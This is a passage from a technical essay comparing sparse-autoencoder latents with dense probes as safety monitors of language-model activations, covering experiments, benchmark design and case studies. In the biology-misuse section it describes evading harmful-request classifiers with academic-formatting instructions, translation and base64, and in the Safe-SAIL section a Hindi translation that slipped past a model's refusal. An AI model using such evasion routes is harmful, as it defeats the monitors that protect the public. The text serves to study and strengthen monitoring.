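The figures are rough because the theory does not specify the constants and the example sets them to 1. Nobody knows how many concepts a real activation contains at once. By the same formula, 4,096 dimensions would meet the linear requirement if no more than about 38 of the million concepts were present. The requirement also covers every concept in every possible combination, but a monitor only has to read one concept in the combinations that actually occur, and a model might represent that concept with very little interference.

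The same limit applies to many SAE latents. Garg and colleagues extend their result to yes-or-no detectors with a threshold, and to linear maps followed by an offset and an increasing function on each output. A ReLU encoder has this form, so a monitor that reads its latents one at a time has no advantage over dense probes here. The result does not directly cover TopK, which compares latents with one another, or k-sparse probes, which combine several latents after the nonlinear step.

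A dense probe that does well on familiar data may still fail on new combinations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* with a simulation in which networks received a scrambled version of two hidden variables. Once a network had about 100 units, a probe could recover both variables almost perfectly, even from an untrained network with random weights. Outside the range of its training data, the probe did worse on the random network than on a trained one unless the random network was very wide.

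### Solving for each input separately

The nonlinear method that Barin Pacela and colleagues use is FISTA, an algorithm from signal processing. Given an activation $h$ and a dictionary $W$ whose columns are concept directions, it looks for the values $f$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Wf \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

This is much like the SAE's training loss, but FISTA minimises it anew for each input:

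1. Set all the values in $f$ to zero.
2. Subtract the current reconstruction $Wf$ from the activation, which leaves the part not yet explained.
3. Compare each direction in the dictionary with that remainder, and raise or lower its value in proportion to the match.
4. Move every value towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross over.
5. Begin the next round slightly further along in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up convergence.
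6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the values settle, typically after 100 to 300 rounds.

Without the speed-up in step 5, one round computes

$$f \leftarrow S\big(f + \eta\,W^{\top}(h - Wf)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ is the shrinking in step 4. In the first round $f$ is zero, so the result is $S(\eta W^{\top}h)$. This is a linear map followed by a threshold, just like an SAE encoder. The SAE stops there, although training can give its encoder different weights from its decoder.

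The later rounds correct for overlap between directions. Suppose concepts 1 and 3 from the earlier three-direction example are both present at a strength of 0.9. Their directions have a dot product of $-0.5$, so each partly cancels the other. With a step size of 1, a negligible penalty and no negative values allowed, the first round gives each concept a value of 0.45. The second gives 0.675 and the third 0.79, and the values then approach 0.9. Concept 2 stays at zero throughout. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would detect concept 1 only from the second round onward.

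These steps do not depend on which concepts occurred together in training, so FISTA can handle a new combination as well as a familiar one, provided that the dictionary is right. The drawback for a monitor is that FISTA needs a hundred or more rounds for each token, while an SAE needs a single pass.

### Dictionary or encoder?

The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with up to ten present at once. With 100 concepts, each activation had 47 numbers. The task was again to tell whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5. For each method, the researchers trained a logistic classifier on the values the method inferred, then tested it on withheld combinations.

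| Method | Dictionary | Inference | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true one | FISTA | About 0.97 at every size |
| Classical dictionary learning | Learned, by alternating FISTA with updates to the directions | FISTA | 0.92 with up to 500 concepts |
| Linear probe | None | None | 0.83 in the same range |
| SAE | The SAE's | The SAE's encoder | No consistent advantage over probing activations |
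| Hybrid | The SAE's | FISTA | No consistent gain over the SAE's encoder |

The SAE result is consistent with SAE probes giving no gain on the 113 real datasets. The oracle shows that the activations contained enough information to do better.

The other rows suggest that the fault lies mainly in the SAE's dictionary. Replacing the true dictionary with the SAE's while keeping FISTA causes a large loss, whereas replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary changes little. The researchers also measured how well each method recovered all the concepts, by matching every inferred value to a true concept and averaging the correlations. SAE encoders scored about 0.15 to 0.4, as did FISTA with the SAEs' dictionaries, while FISTA with a classically learned dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs' decoder vectors had about the right lengths but the wrong directions, and correcting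 their lengths had no effect.

This is good evidence that most of the SAEs had poor dictionaries, but weaker evidence that their encoders were adequate. The experiment did not test a single-pass encoder with the true dictionary, so it does not show how well such an encoder would handle new combinations. The result for the three-concept SAE with the larger encoder suggests that it might do badly.

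The TopK SAE is also an exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary gave a recovery score of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. The encoder seems to have been the weaker part here, so per-input inference could help. According to the paper's main text, TopK's advantage disappears at 5,000 concepts, although a caption in the appendix gives similarities above 0.9 at every size.

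Tuning the penalty $\lambda$ also helped. With 5,000 concepts, it raised the score of FISTA on some SAE dictionaries to about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's own encoder, but this was still far below the oracle's score.

The paper gives two lower bounds for the oracle's recovery score, and both remain in the October 2026 version. One is 0.95, in a section that reports recovery on familiar combinations, and the other is 0.83, which the conclusion gives for withheld combinations. If the two figures refer to different test data, they are compatible, and recovery on new combinations was imperfect even with the true dictionary.

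### Why learned dictionaries failed at 5,000 concepts

Classical dictionary learning also performed much worse as the number of concepts grew. At 5,000 concepts, neither it nor the SAEs found the right directions, and the average cosine similarity with the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35. At 10,000, the recovery score of classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3, and its accuracy was below the linear probe's. Its score fell about equally on familiar and withheld combinations, so the cause was a bad dictionary and had little to do with the combinations being new. The SAEs' scores fell further on withheld combinations than on familiar ones.

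At this size, most of the latents the SAEs activated were wrong. Each input contained ten concepts. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which 0.9 percent were correct, so it identified about one of the ten concepts. The TopK SAE activated ten latents, and on average fewer than one was correct.

A shortage of data may explain much of the breakdown in classical dictionary learning. The experiment used 5,000 training examples at every size. With 500 concepts and up to ten per example, each concept appears about 100 times. With 5,000 concepts, each appears about ten times, and with 10,000, only about five. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 with 100 examples, again about ten appearances per concept, and 0.98 with 1,000 examples. The results at 5,000 concepts and above therefore do not show that large dictionaries are impossible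 to learn.

More data did not fix the SAEs' poor performance in that experiment. As the number of examples grew from 100 to 100,000, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at scores of about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On withheld combinations, classical dictionary learning reached an accuracy of 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68, while every SAE did worse than the probe.

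For a monitor, recovering every concept matters less than detecting one. Dense probes did better at detection than their recovery scores suggest. At large sizes, the linear probe's recovery score was as low as 0.07, but its AUC for the target concept on withheld combinations was still about 0.93. For the SAEs, the researchers chose the latent with the best AUC on familiar data, as someone building a single-latent monitor would. With 100 concepts, that latent's AUC on withheld combinations ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, regardless of how much training data the SAE had. With 1,000 concepts, its AUC approached 0.5 as more concepts were present at once, while the dense probe's fell only from 0.97 to 0.88.

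### Two real language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also tried their method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and on Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 latents and measured probing accuracy on eight text classification datasets, with three training runs per method. For Gemma, they used dictionaries of 16,384 latents at layer 12. The differences between methods were small. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, about 24 per latent, which is very little for either kind of dictionary learning.

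More importantly, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so these results are not evidence about withheld combinations. The artificial experiments remain the only direct evidence, and they assume that activations are exact sums of concept directions. A real model also has no list of true concepts to compare with. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that better inference for each input does not make the inferred values match the concepts a researcher had in mind. The theorem by Peng and colleagues on recovering basic concepts does not apply to withheld combinations, because it assumes texts that cover every combination.

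### Benchmarks that come close

The researchers write that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. Some existing work comes close, but none of it seems to test monitors on a language model's activations.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) tests trained classifiers on combinations of attributes absent from their training data. Its datasets include two collections of text, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crossing these three answers with the presence or absence of negation words gives six groups. CivilComments contains online comments. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how researchers divide them into 16 groups by crossing toxic and non-toxic comments with eight identities that a comment may mention, such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black".

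CivilComments could serve as a first test for monitors. An engineer could remove all toxic comments that mention Muslims, build the monitors on the rest and measure recall on the removed comments. The groups overlap, so the engineer would also have to remove toxic comments that mention Muslims together with another identity. Otherwise the training data would still contain the combination in comments grouped under the other identity.

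Such tests already exist for images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained one linear probe per concept, such as shape, size or position, on 10 percent of all combinations, then measured accuracy on combinations withheld from training. Accuracy was higher for models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of separate parts, one per concept.

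### A crossed test for monitors

A crossed test for language-model monitors could take the form of a table with attributes as rows and entities as columns. In this small example, the entities are languages:

| | English | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone number** | Training | Withheld | Training | Training |
| **Medical detail** | Training | Training | Withheld | Training |
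| **Threat** | Training | Training | Training | Withheld |

The training data also needs harmless texts in every language. Without them, a probe could learn to treat French text itself as a sign of a phone number or a threat.

The pattern of withheld cells matters, because some combinations cannot be inferred from the others even in principle. *Compositional Risk Minimization* gives a condition for this. If an attribute and a language contribute separately, then

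$$\text{phone in Japanese} = \text{phone in English} - \text{medical in English} + \text{medical in Japanese}.$$

All three cells on the right are in the training data, so they determine the fourth. In general, a withheld cell is determined only if its row and column are connected by a chain of training cells, each sharing a row or column with the next. The three-concept experiment doesn't meet the corresponding condition because no training input lacks concept 2, which makes it a harsher test than this table. Even when the condition is met, the paper's guarantee applies to a special kind of classifier. An ordinary classifier can fail on the fourth of four groups after training on the other three.

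A combination can be withheld at three stages. The simplest option is to leave it out of the labelled examples that engineers use to choose latents and train probes. But the SAE and the language model were probably still trained on plenty of Japanese text with phone numbers. To test the dictionary itself, someone would have to filter the combination out of the SAE's training text and retrain the SAE. Filtering it out of the language model's training text as well would be far more expensive.

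The engineer sets each monitor's threshold on the training cells, for example at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and measures recall on each withheld cell. With 100 positive texts in a cell, a recall of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points, which is precise enough to find a serious gap. The engineer also measures false alarms on harmless texts in the same language, since a monitor that flags all Japanese messages would have perfect recall.

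AUC alone could miss a failure here, because it does not depend on where the threshold is set. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to read the positions of objects from an image model's activations, using scenes in one drawing style, and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the predictions kept much of the correct ordering, but their scale was wrong and their raw error became very large.

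Low recall might also mean that the cell is difficult. The engineer can check this by adding the cell to the training data, rebuilding the monitors and testing them on new texts from that cell. If the dense probe now catches the kind of cases it had missed, the earlier misses came from labelled data that lacked the combination. If it still misses them, the attribute is not linearly readable there, or the model does not represent it. If only the monitors on latents miss cases, the engineer can apply the dense probe's weights to the reconstruction to see whether the dictionary lost the information, and run FISTA on the SAE's dictionary to see whether the encoder is the cause.

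A real table could have thousands of cells, too many to withhold each in turn. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose among them. Lu and colleagues estimated a direction, or a small set of directions, for each concept separately, then used the angles between different concepts' directions to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong. The model made more mistakes when the directions were close together. This held for artificial commands, questions that require two steps, and recalling facts in different languages. They predicted the model's own errors, and a monitor's misses may follow a different pattern. But the geometry is similar, since interference between close directions also lowers a probe's score. Withholding some cells with close directions and some with nearly perpendicular ones would test whether the angle predicts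 a monitor's misses too.

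## Monitors built on latents that did well: personal data, biology misuse and topics

Rakuten's personal-data monitor is the clearest case of latents outperforming supervised probes on the same activations. Goodfire trained it on synthetic messages and then tested it on real ones.

### Personal data in real messages

Goodfire trained the dictionary on English and Japanese web text, using activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain latent exceeds a certain value.

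For comparison, the team trained boosted decision trees on the raw activations, where the trees did better than logistic regression or a random forest. They also tried attention probes, which combine information from several tokens, on both activations and latents. As a last baseline, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to find personal data directly in the text.

Recall was measured by exact and partial matches. An exact match requires the monitor to flag precisely the tokens of an item, such as an address. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of them as personal data of any kind. The random forest on latents had higher recall than all the other probes and generalized considerably better from synthetic to real messages. DeBERTa equalled it on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. DeBERTa therefore let fewer items through mostly undetected, and those are the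 misses that matter most for filtering.

The monitor reached an F1 of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when the team prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. It also cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. A probe on raw activations would save about as much, so the low cost is an argument for probes in general rather than for latents.

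Goodfire had not expected latents to win and offers four possible reasons why they did. The shift from synthetic to real data may be larger than in earlier studies. The dictionary is only eight times as wide as the activation, which may limit feature splitting. The task classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text is also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

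The language explanation has some support. On data like the training data, latents outperformed activations in Japanese-only and mixed tests but not in English-only ones. The Japanese-only test used a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation, so latents don't need a small dictionary to do better. But that test also used another version of the model and a slightly different SAE design, so it doesn't isolate any one cause.

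The classifiers may also have contributed. A decision tree tests one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates because a single coordinate rarely represents one concept. This can't be the whole explanation, since attention probes don't have this limitation and still did worse.

### An attribute spread over countless entities

Personal data looks like the hardest version of situation 1, because the toy models suggest that an attribute may have no general latent if it never appears without an entity.

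This problem largely doesn't affect phone numbers. Rakuten has over 44 million monthly users in Japan, and the dictionary has 32,768 latents, so almost no phone number can have its own latent that takes over the general direction. The dictionary has to represent phone numbers through latents that many of them share, such as those for digits, formats and surrounding words.

Names are more likely to be missed, because "Tanaka" is common enough to have its own latent. But the random forest classifier takes every latent in the dictionary as input, and it can learn from labelled examples that the "Tanaka" latent indicates a name. It is most likely to miss a name that was common in the web text used to train the dictionary but absent from the synthetic messages used to train the classifier. That name's latent would never have fired on a labelled name, so the classifier could not have learned to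 use it. Goodfire does not report recall for individual names, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Biology misuse

An earlier test at Anthropic had a more mixed result. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared latents with activations for detecting harmful requests related to biological weapons. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and presented the work as preliminary. The latent-based classifier was a logistic regression on each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They trained it on synthetic prompts and added biology text to the dictionary's training data.

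Pooled latents slightly outperformed pooled activations only on the synthetic test sets, and activations did slightly better on the "human" test set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that the advantage of latents on other tasks mostly disappeared with stronger baselines.

When latents did worse than activations, the researchers closed the gap by training a separate classifier on the reconstruction error and giving its predictions to the main classifier. The error alone did about as well as the latents. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves part of every concept in the error. If so, a signal in the error may also be present in the latents.

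The most favourable result for latents came from prompts that the researchers translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. With a dictionary trained on text that was 90 percent biology data, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on activations. This is close to situation 3, where a familiar attribute occurs in a new combination. The living-room latent failed in a similar test, but the monitor in that test could not use other latents that the languages share.

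Both classifiers also missed most harmful prompts that were combined with instructions for academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words and headers in italics. The classifier that used latents gave a large negative weight to a latent for such formatting. In the synthetic data, these instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, each with a different formatting instruction, or 900 attacks in all. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as harmful, but they rated almost all of the attacks as harmless.

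Both classifiers had learned in training to treat academic formatting as evidence against harm, so the dense probe was vulnerable too, but the latents made the weakness easier to find. When the researchers looked for a similar weakness using the raw activations, they found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had little effect on either classifier.

### Seven topics, token by token

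TopicScope, the topic monitor by Mallagundla and Patel, labels each token of a response as the model writes it. It distinguishes seven topics, including law, finance and healthcare, so a company can notice when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. A language model wrote 10,000 conversations for training and testing, most covering several topics, and marked where each topic began and ended.

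The monitor uses 150 latents from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B. Mallagundla and Patel tried three detectors on these latents: a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each token; a convolutional network, which uses the last 379 tokens; and a small transformer, which can use all the tokens so far. The table gives macro-F1 (the average F1 over the seven topics) on Gemma 3 4B.

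| Detector reads | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with the highest total activation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 1.4 to 3.6 million |
| Latents that differ most between labelled topics | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.4 to 3.6 million |
| The strongest latents at each token | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 14.9 to 42.5 million |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 7.6 to 20.7 million |

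Detectors on raw activations were about as accurate as those on the best latents, so the argument for using latents is that their detectors are smaller. Raw-activation detectors are 2.7 to 10 times as large as those on a fixed set of latents, but only 1.3 to 3.5 times as large if we count the 3.84 million parameters in the SAE's encoders that are needed to compute the latents. All of the difference in detector size comes from the first layer, which takes 25,600 numbers for raw activations and 1,500 for latents. Compressing the activations first, for example with principal components, might remove much of this difference, but the study didn't test that.

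The detectors also worked on text that Gemma generated. With latents chosen by topic labels or separately for each token, they assigned 90 to 98 percent of the tokens to a topic the user had requested. Detectors built on raw activations did about as well in most cases.

Mallagundla and Patel then edited the responses by inserting jokes and small talk, removing a topic or changing the order of the passages. The detectors built on latents lost at most 5 points of macro-F1. Mallagundla and Patel did not repeat these tests on raw activations, so the results don't show that latents are more robust.

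These edits provide little evidence about new combinations, because the researchers sampled the conversations so that every topic could follow every other. Seven topics make 42 ordered pairs, and the conversations contain about 16,000 changes of topic, or almost 400 per pair on average. The topics also follow one another instead of occurring in the same passage, so the monitor never has to recognise, for example, a legal question inside a medical one.

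Reordering the topics in a response did create an arrangement that training lacked, because every training response dealt with the topics in the order of the user's questions. This edit caused the largest loss, 5.0 points, for the transformer on Gemma 3 1B. The convolutional network, which mostly has no access to the user's questions, never lost more than 1.1 points under any edit. The transformer had probably learned to rely on the order.

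The monitor has no label for text outside the seven topics, so it assigned most of the inserted jokes to general news. This lowered one detector's precision on that topic from 84 to 61 percent.

### Many latents, labels and covered combinations

All three monitors feed many latents to a classifier and use labelled examples to decide what each one means. This protects them from some of the gaps found in single latents. For example, a classifier for words that start with S could give positive weight to both the general starts-with-S latent and the latent for "short", if "short" is among its labelled examples.

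In TopicScope, choosing the same number of latents by topic labels instead of total activation raised the recurrent detector's macro-F1 from 87.4 to 96.4. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built detectors of harmful text without labels, using a language model's own neurons instead of SAE latents. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the model's output. These detectors generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

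The training data also covered most of the combinations in the tests. TopicScope's covered every pair of topics, and Rakuten's included both English and Japanese. The main exception is the translated biology prompts, where the results are a good sign for latents. However, the academic-formatting attack shows that a similar classifier can fail badly on a combination that was rare in training. None of the three studies ran a crossed test with combinations withheld from training.

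### One latent for each name

One example of monitoring with single latents comes from a grammar task. In a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's activations at the end of each of 2,000 such prompts, which together used 16 names.

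For every name, at least one latent fired strongly when that name was the indirect object and only weakly when it was the giver. The toy calculation predicts this for an attribute that never appears alone. The role of indirect object always belongs to some name, and the dictionary was more than large enough to hold a separate latent for each name in that role.

The ten most selective latents each detected their own name with an AUC of 1.00. Recall stayed at 100 percent when Munigety changed the places and objects or reworded the sentence. False alarms rose from 1 percent to 3 percent with new places and objects, and to 4 percent with the new wording. The negative examples did not contain the monitored name, which made the task easier than telling the name's two roles apart.

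All of these tests used familiar names. On eight new names, none of the ten latents was the most active. A different latent fired most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. A monitor limited to the original ten would probably miss these names, although the SAE did respond to them. Munigety did not train a dense probe, so it is unclear whether one would have recognised the role regardless of the name.

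The study's cost estimate leaves out this gap because it assumes that all queries involve monitored names. It also assumes that a customer-service system confuses two names in 2 percent of queries and that each uncaught error costs $50. The expected cost per 1,000 queries is then $1,000 without a monitor and $8.96 with one. If a tenth of the queries involved unmonitored names and the monitor missed all the errors in them, those errors alone would cost $100.

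### Searching for safety latents

Finding the relevant latents for broad safety topics is a large task. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched dictionaries built for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and described 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They had a language model rewrite many queries, removing one concept from each and changing as little else as possible. They then looked for latents that fired on the originals but not on the rewrites.

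The result depended heavily on how many latents were active at a time. In dictionaries for one layer, the search found 366 safety latents with 20 active, 1,160 with 200 active, and none with 2,000 active, even though reconstruction kept improving. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations very well and still be nearly useless for finding safety concepts.

Many of the latents were narrow, responding for example to the titles of Chinese adult content or to patterns in the addresses of adult websites. Weng and colleagues tested three latents that closely tracked adult websites by asking the model about the main function of 20 web addresses. The three latents barely fired on onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently classified it as an adult site. The researchers suggest that the model used other latents they had not observed, or that it associates the site only weakly with explicit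 content. Absorption by a latent for OnlyFans would fit the first explanation. A dense probe on the same activations could help decide between the two, but the researchers did not train one.

Another gap appeared when a request was translated from English to Hindi. The model refused the English version, which involved the sexual exploitation of a child, but gave a harmful reply to the Hindi one. One latent related to exploitation fell from 0.62 in English to 0 in Hindi, and another fell from 0.47 to 0.18. A monitor built on these latents would therefore be weakest on the request that the model failed to refuse. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model did not properly understand the concept in Hindi. If they are right, a dense probe would probably miss the request too.

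### Discovery and detection

Safe-SAIL started from four known topics and found distinctions within them that nobody had specified. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery, in which a researcher asks, for example, which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar idea such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher could not have named it beforehand. Detection instead starts with a named concept, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs.

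They attribute the poor detection results partly to the information lost in reconstruction. This loss limits how well the best possible classifier can perform, but it doesn't determine which classifier will do better when training examples are limited or unrepresentative. The Rakuten monitor beat probes on the full activations even though it detects known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite it among a growing number of positive results and do not rule out SAEs for detection. Goodfire, which built the monitor, has become more cautious. According to Mallagundla and Patel, its practical guide of September 2026 recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance.

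The biology study supports using sparse dictionaries for discovery. Nobody was looking for academic formatting, but reading the classifier's most important latents revealed a weakness involving it, which the dense probe shared. However, this worked because the dictionary had a latent for academic formatting. A concept that exists only as a part of many specific latents is much harder to find.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 headlines and checks each of 32,768 latents for a link with clicks. A concept occurs in 10 percent of the headlines and raises clicks by 0.2 standard deviations. For a latent that fires on a share $p$ of $N$ headlines with an effect $\delta$, the strength of the evidence in standard errors is about

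$$z = \delta\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

With so many latents to check, a result needs a $z$ of about 4.8 to stand out from chance.

| How the dictionary represents the concept | Share of headlines per latent | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| One latent that always fires | 10% | 6.0 |
| One latent that misses a fifth of cases | 8% | 5.4 |
| Twenty specific latents and no general one | 0.5% each | 1.4 each |

Discovery can therefore succeed despite a gap that would be serious for a monitor. In this example, though, it fails if there is no general latent at all, and the researcher would then have to group related latents before testing them. One way might be to use a meta-SAE, like the one that found a "German" direction inside the "Einstein" latent, because it looks for directions that many latents share.

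Once a researcher has discovered and named a concept, they can train a dense probe for it. The labelled examples should include texts on which the latent did not fire. Otherwise, the researcher could not use them to test whether the probe misses the same cases as the latent.
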